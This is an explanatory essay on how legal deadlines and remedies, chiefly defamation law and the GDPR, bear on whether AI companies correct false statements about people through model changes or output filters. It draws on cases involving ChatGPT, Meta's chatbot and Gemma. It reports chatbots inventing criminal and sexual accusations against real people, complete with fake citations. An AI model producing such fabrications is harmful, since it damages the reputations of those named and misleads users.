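# How legal deadlines and remedies shape where AI companies correct their systems

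## Where in an AI system can a wrong answer be corrected?

When an AI chatbot makes a false statement about a real person, the company behind it can block the statement before it reaches users, which can take minutes, or change the model, which usually takes weeks or months. Three bodies of law bear on that choice. Defamation law protects reputation, data protection law gives people rights over information about them, and takedown rules require companies to remove certain content, often within a fixed time. Some of the legal deadlines are much shorter than the time it takes to train a model, which may push companies toward blocking. But companies rarely say why they corrected a system in one place and not another, and there are also engineering reasons to choose blocking.

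A chatbot consists of a large language model and the ordinary software around it. To make the model, a developer runs a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts well how text continues across an enormous body of examples. In post-training, developers train the model further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers. When someone asks a question, the model computes a reply from its weights and whatever text the surrounding software supplies. A correction is model-level if it changes the weights, and output-layer if it changes what users see in any other way.

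The same model often reaches people through several channels: a consumer app, a developer interface that other companies use to build the model into their products, and, for some models, weights that anyone can download. A correction in one channel does not necessarily carry over to the others.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot about Ellen Marsh, a fictional secondary-school teacher, and the chatbot answers that Marsh was convicted of fraud. Marsh has no criminal record, and she complains to the company. Knowing how the answer arose would help the company fix it.

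### Where the false conviction comes from

The model contains no record on Marsh in which someone could correct a wrong entry under "criminal history". *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), by a large team of computer scientists and lawyers including Bogen and Cooper, explains that nobody can cleanly locate and delete a single piece of information in a model's weights. The falsehood may not even have a source.

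Perhaps a local blog once wrongly reported that Marsh had defrauded her school, and the post ended up in the training text. Memorisation, a model's retention of training text closely enough to reproduce it, would then explain the answer. But a model can also keep the gist of a false story and lose the details. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The models asserted that there had been arrests for arson even when they no longer reproduced the posts' inflated number. When the researchers varied the number and the wording separately, the misleading wording produced the arrest story even where the training text kept the number at 24. So if the blog post gave a sum of money and a date, the model may still repeat the accusation after a correction removes those details.

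The same researchers found that direct questions are an unreliable test. After heavy training on false facts, eight models chose the planted answer to 95.8 to 100 percent of direct questions, but they made the corresponding choices in a guessing game only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. Asking the chatbot whether Marsh has a conviction would not show how the model uses her name in other tasks, for example when it summarises job applications.

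The answer may also combine true facts about different people. For example, a court may have convicted an accountant who is also named Ellen Marsh. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) collected 500 names from Wikipedia that each belong to several people, gave language models five retrieved passages per name, and asked for a biography. One model described a Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with the death year of a figure in American football. Wikipedia supports each claim, so a standard accuracy score, which checks claims one by one, gave the paragraph 100 percent. When human annotators checked all the claims about one apparent person against one real person, the scores of two open models fell by 8 to 16 percent. Those models date from 2023, and ChatGPT already did much better in the same test, so the figures are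 a poor guide to current systems. If Marsh's case is the same kind of error, the system has to be corrected to tell the two women apart, because the reports about the accountant are accurate and deleting them would be the wrong fix.

Or the model may have generated the conviction from nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that this should happen even if the training text contains no errors at all. Their argument links writing to a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Take an even mix of true statements and random plausible falsehoods, and count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's rate of false output then obeys

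error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| the number of plausible false ones, and δ a measure of how badly the model's probabilities match the training text. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and δ is usually small after the initial training. No pattern lets a model work out a stranger's birthday either, so the misclassification rate is high. One consequence is that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The bound applies before post-training, which can teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to, because most tests of AI models give points for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know". They asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's own dissertation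 and got three different titles, all wrong.

Models are likely to make up details about a schoolteacher such as Marsh because she rarely appears in the training text. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on things that do not exist, treats the link between rarity and invented details as well established. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of the mechanism in one of the company's small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. It reports that a circuit for declining to answer is on by default and that a signal for familiar names switches it off. If a name is familiar enough to trigger the signal but the model has no other information about the person, it produces a plausible answer anyway. Deleting the few accurate web pages about Marsh from the training text would not help, and might conceivably make things worse if her name survived elsewhere, such as in a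 staff list. A better fix is to train the model to abstain, which would also help many other people.

Marsh cannot tell from the answer which of these happened. The company is more likely to find out, because it can search its training text and its record of retrieved pages, but it may still not know.

### The places where engineers can intervene

**Training data.** Deleting the blog post from the training text doesn't change the existing model's weights, so the company has to train a new model without the post. Researchers often treat this as the ideal standard for removal, but it is slow. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps statistics on AI models, lists training times of 89 days for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, 90 for xAI's Grok 3 and 133 for LG's EXAONE 4.0, and testing and release take additional time. Separately, Epoch AI estimates that training times for the largest language models have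 grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than roughly nine months make little economic sense. No company would start such a run for one teacher, but it could collect many requests and apply them all to the next model.

Retraining also doesn't guarantee a correction. The engineers must find every copy and paraphrase of the post. Even then, as Bogen and colleagues point out, a model can generate a phone number after every training document containing it has been removed, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. It could generate a false report of fraud in the same way, because it has also learned what news reports about fraud look like.

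**Existing weights.** Engineers can instead alter the finished model. Model editing changes a small part of the weights to alter one stored fact. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training data without full retraining, for example by running the training procedure in reverse on that data so that its wording becomes less probable. *SoK*, a survey of such methods by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), separates those that aim to remove knowledge from those that aim only to keep it out of the answers. Altering the model takes much less computation than a full training run, but the company still has to check that nothing else broke. The old fact may also remain in the model. In *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) edited the US president's surname in a small model and got the old name back by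 rewording the question.

**Later training.** The company can also add post-training examples in which the model is asked about an obscure person's criminal record and correctly answers that it has no information. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new post-training and its own round of tests. That average of one every two or three months reflects a release schedule, and an urgent update could presumably go faster. The new weights reach the app and the developer interface once the company installs them in both. As with every model-level correction, people who have downloaded the old weights keep the old behaviour unless they replace them.

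**Standing instructions.** Most chatbots receive a system prompt, which is text the company places before every conversation. Changing it takes hours at most. When an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI changed the prompt the same night it decided to act. But one change may not reach every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the prompt in its Claude apps do not apply to the developer interface, and chats with web search use different versions from some chats without it. An instruction about Marsh would have to go into each version. It would also have to name her, and probably the accusation, in text that accompanies everybody's conversations. The model's weights would stay the same, and the model may not follow the instruction every time.

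**Retrieved documents.** Many chatbots use retrieval, which means they look up documents when they answer and give them to the model. If the blog post came from a web search, the company can exclude that page from its results, and can do so quickly if it controls the index. Otherwise Marsh depends on the search provider or the blogger. Excluding the page affects only answers that use that search system, and the model still answers from its weights when search is off. Even with search on, it can treat Marsh and the accountant as one person, as the models in Chiang and Lee's test did with different people despite being given accurate documents.

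An **output filter** checks the reply on its way to the user. The crudest kind is a name filter, which stops a response when a listed person's name appears. ChatGPT users have run into several of these. Microsoft offers developers on its cloud service a block list of up to 10,000 terms, which can be exact words or patterns. A new term takes effect in about five minutes, and a match cuts the reply off at that point. These are a developer's own settings for a single product, so they show how fast filtering can be, not what any consumer app does. With a name filter, the chatbot stops calling Marsh a fraudster, but its reply is also cut off when a pupil asks who runs the chess club, or when anyone asks about another Ellen Marsh. A reply that refers to her as "the maths teacher at Northfield School" may still get past the filter. The company also has to keep her name on file to block it.

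Finally, the company can withdraw the model, either by going back to an earlier version or by switching it off. Going back took OpenAI about 24 hours in the flattery case, but an earlier version may contain the same falsehood about Marsh. Switching the model off removes it from every channel the company runs, but users also lose everything useful it did, and copies of the weights on other people's computers keep working.

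### What Marsh can ask for

Damages are money paid to compensate for harm. Marsh might seek them in a defamation suit, and such suits against AI companies are starting to make progress. In July 2026, Google failed to have one dismissed at an early stage (*Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, Claims Journal, 2026). A company can satisfy a damages judgment by paying, without changing its chatbot, though the risk of having to pay again gives it a reason to change something.

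An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, with penalties for disobedience. Marsh would want one to stop the company's model from repeating the accusation. A filter might achieve that if it also catches rewordings. But a model can phrase the same accusation in many ways and may give different answers to the same question, so a company will find it hard to promise that the statement will never come back.

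Data protection law gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected (rectification) and, in certain cases, to have data about them deleted (erasure). Marsh's request for accurate data, or for no data, seems to apply to the model itself, but this is disputed. Nolte and colleagues argue that both rights extend to information inside the weights, while the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark take the view that language models contain no personal data. It is also unclear what the company would be correcting if the model generated the conviction afresh.

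A takedown duty is a legal duty to remove specific content, often within a fixed time after the company receives a complaint about it, called a notice. This suits a blog post or an uploaded image because each has an address. If the chatbot's answer is saved on a shared page, the company can delete that page, but the chatbot may still give the same answer to the next parent who asks about Marsh.

The table sets out how the correction points compare. The speeds are rough, and assume that the company has already decided to act.

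| Correction point | Speed | Reach | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, with full retraining | Months | App and developer interface once the new model replaces the old; not existing downloads | Missed copies and paraphrases; the ability to generate the claim afresh |
| Existing weights (editing or unlearning) | Less than full retraining; testing adds time | App and developer interface after installation; not existing downloads | Possibly the same claim under another wording; possible damage to other answers |
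| Later training | Weeks to months | App and developer interface after installation; not existing downloads | Traces of the claim in the weights; some wrong guesses |
| Standing instructions | Hours | Often the app alone; not downloads | The weights; replies that ignore the instruction |
| Retrieved documents | Fast in the company's own index, otherwise at the publisher's or search provider's pace | Only answers that use that search system | The weights; mix-ups between people with the same name |
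| Output filter | Minutes to hours | Only products that run the filter; not downloads | The weights; rewordings that avoid the listed term |
| Withdrawal | About a day for a return to an earlier version | Every channel that the company runs; not downloads | Downloaded copies; any falsehood that the earlier version shares |

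## What have AI companies done when named people complained?

Ellen Marsh is fictional, but chatbots have made similar accusations against real people, and journalists reported what happened after a few of them complained. In the best-known cases, the company blocked a name, had its chatbot refuse questions about a person, or removed a model from one website. None of these companies is known to have changed a model's weights in response, though such a change would be hard for outsiders to detect.

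### Brian Hood and the first blocked name

Brian Hood was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of Australia's central bank, when he discovered in 2005 that the company was bribing foreign officials. He reported it, and criminal convictions followed. He later became mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne, where members of the public told him that ChatGPT named him as one of the culprits. Hood told The Courier, a regional newspaper, that the answers ran to five or six paragraphs, some of them entirely correct about names, dates and places, but that they also included the claim that he had spent 30 months in jail.

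An Australian mayor's lawyers sent OpenAI a concerns notice, the formal complaint that comes before a defamation suit in Australia. *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (Reuters, 5 April 2023) reported that he might sue if the company did not correct ChatGPT's claims about him. He gave OpenAI 28 days to do so, according to *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Ars Technica, 2024).

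Accounts of what happened next conflict. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI agreed within the 28 days to filter out the false statements. *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case* (Panichi, February 2024) reports that the case was quietly settled and that Hood's lawyer confirmed OpenAI had agreed to remove the incorrect content. But Hood told The Courier that OpenAI ignored his notice, then replied aggressively after several reminders and relied on a small disclaimer on its website. He said he dropped the case because a trial would have cost him tens of thousands of dollars. Both versions could be partly true, since a company can agree to suppress a statement without accepting liability for it.

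Accounts differ less on what users saw. According to Hood, OpenAI made the older version of ChatGPT return an error when someone asked about his past, and adjusted the newer version so that it described his role correctly. The Australian media-law academic Derek Wilding, in *Test case tanks*, also wrote that the newer model, GPT-4, did not repeat the accusation. A reader of the technology blog Techdirt noticed the error about a month after Hood's threat. So OpenAI probably needed a few weeks, and may have spent most of that time on correspondence rather than engineering.

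The newer version's correct answer may not have come from a correction, although it looks like one made to the model itself. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, before Reuters reported the threat, and a stronger model may simply have learned the facts of the scandal better. Hood could see that the answer was right, but not whether OpenAI had corrected it.

Whatever OpenAI did, it weakened Hood's legal position. He told The Courier that the changes limited the harm to his reputation and so reduced the damages he could expect to win, while a trial would still cost as much.

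### Six names that stopped ChatGPT

The block on Hood's name attracted little attention until 26 November 2024, when someone on Reddit asked why ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". Over the following week, people tried other names and found that it also could not write "Brian Hood", "Jonathan Turley", "Jonathan Zittrain", "David Faber" or "Guido Scorza".

*The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (The Wall Street Journal, 2024) reports that ChatGPT would start to answer, delete what it had written and show the message "I'm unable to produce a response." Entrepreneur found that the user could not then type anything else in that conversation and could only regenerate the reply, which brought the error back.

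Two tests show roughly where OpenAI placed the filter. 404 Media reported in *Not Just 'David Mayer'* that the error also appeared when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. That request does not contain the name, so the filter must have been checking the reply. Ars Technica found that the names caused no problems in OpenAI's developer interface or in its Playground, a website for testing models, so the filter was in the ChatGPT product and not in the model's weights. Ars Technica did not report whether the old accusations still came out through the developer interface.

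The filter also caught namesakes, so a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list.

OpenAI first explained the "David Mayer" error by saying that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Mind Matters, this was one of OpenAI's internal privacy tools, which the company would not describe further. By Monday 2 December, six days after the Reddit post, the name worked again. The other five names still produced the error when Ars Technica published its list, so OpenAI evidently did not regard them as the same mistake.

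### Who had actually complained?

Of the people on the list, only Hood is known to have threatened OpenAI with legal action. Much of what is public about the others comes from Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* and Turley's account in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*.

| Name | Known complaint | Reason for the block |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | Threatened a defamation suit in 2023 | Hood and his lawyer both describe OpenAI as acting after the complaint |
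| Jonathan Turley, US law professor | Objected publicly in April 2023; did not sue | Inferred from his public objection |
| Guido Scorza, Italian data protection lawyer | Wrote in 2023 about using EU law to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted | Inferred by Techdirt from that post |
| Jonathan Zittrain, Harvard law professor | None; he made no threat and did not ask for a block | Unknown |
| David Faber, CNBC presenter | None known | Unknown |
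| David Mayer, a name that many people share | None known | A mistake, according to OpenAI |

ChatGPT falsely said that Turley had been accused of sexual harassment on a trip to Alaska with students from Georgetown, where he has never taught. It cited a Washington Post article that does not exist. Turley wrote about this in April 2023 but did not sue, and he says OpenAI never contacted him. For more than a year, people who asked ChatGPT about him got an error. The link between his public objection and the block is inferred. If it is real, a company may suppress a name without receiving a lawyer's letter, perhaps to avoid one. Turley thinks the blocked names have false stories in common, but he gives no example of one about Zittrain or Faber. He says that Mayer, a theatre historian who died in 2023, had trouble traveling because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used his name. ChatGPT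 had no part in that. The Wall Street Journal also mentions David Mayer de Rothschild as someone the Mayer block may have concerned, but he told the Guardian that he had not asked for his name to be removed.

OpenAI blocked the names of some people who had not sued, but suing did not always lead to a block. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT produced text accusing him of embezzlement. When Ars Technica tried his name, ChatGPT answered normally.

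Techdirt and Ars Technica disagreed about how much of this was established. Ars Technica claimed in its headline that "we know why" the names broke ChatGPT. Techdirt called that false and wrote that the article offered little beyond existing speculation. Benj Edwards, the Ars Technica reporter, replied in the comments that the filter originated in April 2023 after the settlement with Hood and was meant to stop ChatGPT making up false information about people. He added that OpenAI reads his articles and had not disputed this.

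Edwards has good evidence that a complaint led to Hood's block, which people noticed in 2023, soon after the threat. His evidence for the others is weaker, because OpenAI did not answer his questions about the names and companies leave articles undisputed for many reasons. In the article he says only that complaints "likely" explain the remaining names, which is more cautious than its headline. Techdirt's headline also goes beyond the evidence by giving the motive as avoiding "nuisance threats", which is a reasonable guess about Hood but has no known basis for Zittrain or Faber.

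It is unclear whether any of the blocks still operate in 2026. In *Why Won't ChatGPT Say This One Name?*, an undated thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user reports that every version of ChatGPT gives the error for "Brian Hood". Another participant mentions the David Mayer block as something in the past, so the thread must be later than December 2024. If the user is right, the filter by then applied even to models that could have described Hood correctly.

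### Meta's fix for Robby Starbuck

The American conservative activist Robby Starbuck waited longer. He alleged in *Starbuck v Meta* (2025) that Meta's chatbot told people he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and had been arrested and charged for it. According to The Daily Signal, he was in Tennessee that day and was never charged over the riot.

HotAir (2025) gives the dates from Starbuck's lawsuit. On 8 August 2024, a lawyer for Meta wrote that the company was taking the matter seriously and investigating. On 23 August, she wrote that Meta had done enough to stop the false claims and considered the matter closed. Starbuck alleges that the claims continued, and that Meta removed his name from the chatbot's written answers months after his first complaint. By the time he sued, at the end of April 2025, the chatbot answered direct questions about him with "Sorry,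 I can't help you with this request right now."

Starbuck told Fortune that the refusals did not solve the problem either. His name still appeared in news stories that Meta presented to users, who could then ask the chatbot for more about him.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologised within days of the lawsuit. In a post quoted by Deseret News (2025), he wrote that "the fix we put in place didn't address the underlying problem" and that he was working with the product team on possible solutions. Companies rarely admit this much. Kaplan did not say what the fix was. Deseret News took him to mean the refusal message, and if so, he was conceding that an output-layer correction had failed. But he may have meant the steps from August 2024, and nobody outside Meta knows what those were.

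Starbuck later sued Google as well, alleging that it "sat back and did nothing" about his complaints, as ABA Journal reported in *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*.

### Google's withdrawal of Gemma

Google acted when Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained about Gemma in the autumn of 2025. Gemma is a Google language model whose weights anyone can download. At the time, it was also available in AI Studio, Google's website for developers to try its models.

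At a Senate hearing on 29 October, Blackburn told a Google vice president that Gemma had generated a made-up child rape accusation against Starbuck and a statement that she had defended him. Blackburn (2025), a letter dated the next day, reports that when Gemma was asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, it generated a story about a state trooper, non-consensual acts and a 1987 campaign. Her campaign was in 1998, and no such trooper or accusation exists. The news links Gemma provided led to error pages or unrelated stories.

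Blackburn asked unusually precise questions about where the fault lay. She wanted to know whether the accusation came from the training data, from fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) or from what happens when the model answers. She asked what Google would do to remove the material from Gemma, and set a deadline of 6 November.

Google acted well before that, but not in the way she had asked. She published the letter on Friday 31 October. Hours later Google announced that it was pulling Gemma from AI Studio, according to an Ars Technica report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*. The announcement was vague about the reason, but the timing leaves little doubt that the letter prompted it. Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported that Google said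 it had not meant consumers to use Gemma for factual information. Developers could still reach the model through the developer interface.

Google removed Gemma from AI Studio but did not change the model. It still offered Gemma through some of its other services, and it could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded. Blackburn made this objection in a second letter, published in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). By her account, Google had replied that such fabrications are unavoidable in language models and that removing Gemma from AI Studio was a sufficient remedy. She answered that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of other products. She also wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, though that figure probably counts downloads, not people.

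Her other argument was weaker. Google's main model, Gemini, did not invent an accusation when given the same question, and she took this as proof that Google could have prevented Gemma's answer. It shows that Google can offer a chatbot that gets this question right. But Gemini is a different model with different software around it, so its answer is weak evidence that Google could have corrected Gemma's weights, and even weaker evidence that it could have done so in a week.

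Blackburn called the output defamation but did not threaten to sue in either letter. Google may have feared a lawsuit, but a member of the Senate committee questioning the company had also just criticised it in public. The speed of the withdrawal is therefore poor evidence of the effect of defamation law in particular.

### Corrections that outsiders would miss

These cases probably make blocking look more common than it is, compared with changes to the weights. The ChatGPT filter showed an error message that anyone could reproduce in seconds and post on Reddit. If OpenAI had instead trained its next model to say that it knew of no accusations against Turley, users would have seen an ordinary answer and had nothing to report.

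Even when an answer improves, as GPT-4's account of Hood did, users cannot tell which part of the system improved it. Similarly, Meta's refusal message reads like the product of a filter, but an instruction to the model could also produce it.

Putting the same question to the app and the developer interface can help show where a company made a correction. If the accusation has disappeared from the app but the same model still produces it through the developer interface, the company has changed something around the model. If it has disappeared from both, a change to the weights becomes more plausible, although a filter could cover both. With downloadable models such as Gemma, researchers can also compare the old weights with any new release.

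People found the six filtered names by guessing, so there may have been others that nobody thought to try. The public record also mostly covers people who can attract attention, such as a senator, a mayor, an activist with a large following and a law professor with a newspaper column. A schoolteacher like Marsh would more likely have to fill in a form.

### What OpenAI offers everyone else

OpenAI has such a form, and anyone can use it, with or without a ChatGPT account. *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, a help page the company updated in 2026, describes the procedure. A person can ask OpenAI to stop information from "appearing in ChatGPT responses" if it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. They submit the request through an online privacy portal, under the heading "Remove personal data from ChatGPT responses".

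Marsh would have to supply proof of identity, links to specific chats that contain the claim, and detailed reasons why it is wrong. The links could be hard to get, because she heard about the accusation from a parent and ChatGPT may answer differently when she asks the question herself. She would also need evidence, because OpenAI says it cannot independently investigate disputed facts. A court decision or something equally authoritative would help, but people who have never been involved in a court case do not usually have such a document.

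OpenAI then weighs her privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. Among other things, it considers whether she has a public role, how sensitive and how old the information is, and what harm it does her. For criminal allegations, it also considers whether the information is accurate and reflects how any proceedings ended. No single factor is decisive, and OpenAI may refuse. A private person facing an invented conviction should have a strong case under these criteria if she can show that it is invented.

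If OpenAI agrees to a request, it promises to keep the information out of ChatGPT. It does not say on the page how it does this, how long it takes or whether the change extends to products that other companies build on its models. Either a name filter or retraining would satisfy the wording. An earlier version of the form was worded with similar caution. The Decoder described it as a way to ask for the removal of personal data from OpenAI's "models or products", but the OpenAI text it quoted referred to removal from "ChatGPT outputs" and did not guarantee it.

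Removing a claim is also different from correcting it. Under OpenAI's privacy policy, as ConductAtlas quotes it, people can request "a correction or removal" of inaccurate output about them, but the procedure on the help page is for removal. The difference is small for Marsh, who would be content if ChatGPT never mentioned a conviction. Hood had more to lose from removal, because he had in fact exposed the bribery, and ChatGPT's output cannot include this if it cannot include his name.

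People who think OpenAI has mishandled a request can complain to their data protection authority, as the privacy group noyb and the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik have done.

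## What do data protection rights require, and how fast?

People in the European Union can also exercise legal rights by filling in a form like OpenAI's. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 in the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, covers personal data, meaning any information, true or false, about an identified or identifiable person. If Ellen Marsh lives in Ireland, the chatbot's statement that she has a fraud conviction is therefore personal data about her, at least once it appears on a parent's screen. The regulation's duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For a consumer chatbot, that is normally the company that runs it.

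Several articles of the GDPR bear on her complaint.

| Provision | Duty or power | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Art. 5(1)(d), accuracy | Take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data | Without delay |
| Art. 12(3), replies | Tell the person what the company has done about her request | One month, plus two more where complex or numerous requests make that necessary |
| Art. 16, rectification | Correct inaccurate data about the person | Without undue delay |
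| Art. 17, erasure | Delete data about the person on any of six grounds | Without undue delay |
| Art. 18, restriction | Keep the data but largely stop using them while checking a disputed fact | For as long as the check takes |
| Art. 19, recipients | Pass on the correction, deletion or restriction to everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or disproportionate | None stated |
| Art. 58(2), regulators | Order compliance, limit or ban the processing, or impose a fine | The regulator can set one |

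Article 12(3) gives the company one month to tell Marsh what it has done. Article 16 sets no number of days for the correction itself. In practice the month serves as a deadline for both, because a company that has done nothing by then must give her its reasons and tell her that she can complain to a regulator or go to court. The company can extend the time to three months in total, but it must tell her so and explain why within the first month.

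Three months is far longer than a company needs to add a filter, but too short to train and test a large new model. The company could still include a correction in a post-training update it had already planned, so the timetable alone does not force it to settle for a filter.

Breaches of the accuracy principle or of people's rights can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so ignoring Marsh would be risky. A company that blocks her name within the month can tell her it has acted, but the block may not satisfy the law.

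### Would a block be enough?

The right to rectification is the hardest for a name filter to satisfy. Article 16 entitles Marsh to accurate data, and a chatbot that cuts off its reply at her name gives no data at all. Engineers can sometimes make the data accurate without changing the model's weights. An instruction or a retrieved document that led the chatbot to answer correctly would come much closer to rectification than the filter does.

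The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) gives the company more discretion. The company can delete inaccurate data instead of correcting it, it need only take reasonable steps, and accuracy depends partly on the purpose of the processing. European regulators have not been persuaded by the argument that a model exists to produce plausible text and that a disclaimer warns users of this. Their taskforce on ChatGPT reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's transparency measures help users avoid misreading the output but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024).

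The word "reasonable" may help companies more, because a regulator can hardly require them to correct one fact in a model's weights if nobody has a reliable way to do it. But methods improve, so a filter that satisfied the principle in 2023 might not satisfy it in 2027.

Erasure is harder to judge. Marsh would first need one of the six grounds in Article 17. For example, she could object to the company's use of her data or argue that the use is unlawful. The company could refuse if it needed the data for freedom of expression and information, but that is a weak defence for keeping an invented conviction. If the company agrees to erasure but only adds her name to a filter, it has hidden the accusation without deleting anything, in the ordinary sense of the word.

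Yet European law already accepts something similar for search engines. In *Google Spain* (2014), decided under the GDPR's predecessor, the EU's Court of Justice held that Google could be required to remove links to old newspaper notices about a man's debts from the results for his name. The notices stayed online, and the links could still appear in other searches. A chatbot company could argue that its name filter is the same remedy. The comparison is imperfect because Google removes selected links and leaves the other results, whereas the ChatGPT filter stopped every reply that contained the name. A chatbot also writes the accusation itself, while Google was linking to somebody else's page.

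A block most resembles restriction under Article 18 of the GDPR. When Marsh contests the accuracy of data about her, she can demand that the company stop using them while it checks, except for storage and a few other purposes such as legal claims. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, list making the data unavailable to users as one way to restrict them, which is close to a description of an output filter.

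This suggests an order in which the company blocks the accusation on the day Marsh complains, checks it, and then corrects or deletes it. The privacy group noyb seems to read the law this way. In a complaint to Norway's regulator, it asked for restriction as an interim measure during the investigation and for a corrected model at the end (noyb, 2025). On this reading, a quick block is proper, and the company goes wrong only if it leaves the block in place and does nothing more.

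A filter may not even qualify as restriction, though. ChatGPT's name filter did not cover OpenAI's developer interface, so other companies' products could still use any false data in the model's weights.

Filters also don't correct what people have already received. The parent who read that Marsh was a fraudster is a recipient of the data, so under Article 19 the company should tell that parent about the correction unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. In the Norwegian case, noyb asked the regulator to have OpenAI notify everyone who had received the output. If the weights are personal data, everyone who downloaded them is also a recipient. For a model like Gemma, Google probably could not reach them all.

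Under Article 58(2) of the GDPR, a regulator can order a company to bring its processing into compliance "in a specified manner and within a specified period". The regulator can therefore choose the method, and could in principle require a change to the model's weights. No European regulator is known to have ordered such a change to correct a statement about a named person.

### Do the weights contain personal data?

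Such an order would make sense only if the GDPR reached the model itself, and European regulators disagree about that.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) takes the narrowest view, that a language model stores no personal data. A model divides text into fragments called tokens, so the name Mia Müller typically becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". During training, the model learns how tokens relate, for instance that "ller" often follows "Mü". The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or that person's property. The commissioner argues that neither the tokens nor the learned relationships do this.

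Researchers have nevertheless extracted personal information from models. The commissioner replies that such attacks take expertise, money and usually access to the training text, and may be illegal in Germany. Under EU law, data is personal only if someone can be identified from it by lawful means that do not take disproportionate effort.

In one of the commissioner's examples, which is close to Marsh's case, someone types her own name into an organisation's chatbot and gets incorrect information. She can demand rectification and, where the conditions apply, erasure of the input and output, but not of the model. The accuracy principle does not apply to the model either. If this is right, only the output needs correcting, and an output-layer correction can fully satisfy the law.

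The argument about fragments would apply equally to text on a hard disk, where letters are also stored as numbers that mean nothing individually. Nolte and colleagues make this point with image and sound files, which count as personal data if they identify someone, although nobody can read the raw file. The commissioner rejects a related comparison with encryption because a key restores an encrypted text completely, while nothing restores a model's whole training text. That is true, but it does not address the passages that a model does reproduce. Nolte and colleagues cite estimates that models memorise between 0.1 and 10 percent of their training data word for word.

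Getting personal information out of a chatbot doesn't always take an attack, since users can simply ask about someone. Germany's federal data protection commissioner is less sceptical than Hamburg's. In opening a public consultation on AI models, BfDI (2025) stated that large language models can reproduce personal information from their training data "verbatim and meaningfully".

In December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national regulators sit, issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The EDPB concluded that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and that regulators should examine each model separately. A model counts as anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if two probabilities are insignificant for every person whose data went into training: the probability that somebody could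 extract personal data directly from the model, and the probability that somebody could obtain such data by asking it questions, intentionally or not.

Companies would find this test hard to pass with a model that can give information about millions of people. The EDPB adds that a model cannot be anonymous if its developer designed it to answer questions about specific people with personal data from its training. A general-purpose chatbot does something very similar whenever it uses its training to tell a user who a mayor is, though it is not built solely for that purpose.

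Filters reduce the second probability, which is that a question brings out personal data. But the EDPB also wants regulators to consider direct access to the model, where there is no filter. A filter in an app therefore does little to make a downloadable model anonymous.

The EDPB mentions output filters again in a list of extra safeguards. Companies that train on personal data without people's consent usually rely on their "legitimate interests", which must not be outweighed by the interests of the people concerned. Filters and techniques for suppressing personal data after training can help companies meet that test. But the EDPB warns against confusing these safeguards with measures that the law requires anyway. The list does not prove that a filter satisfies Article 16, and the opinion does not examine rectification.

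Nolte and colleagues spell out the consequences further than the EDPB does. They compare personal data in weights to pseudonymised data, which the GDPR protects even though they identify someone only when combined with other information. Downloading, storing or sharing a model that contains such data would then itself be processing, so university researchers and model-hosting sites could have duties too. Marsh could demand a correction in the weights, and a filter would leave the inaccurate data in place.

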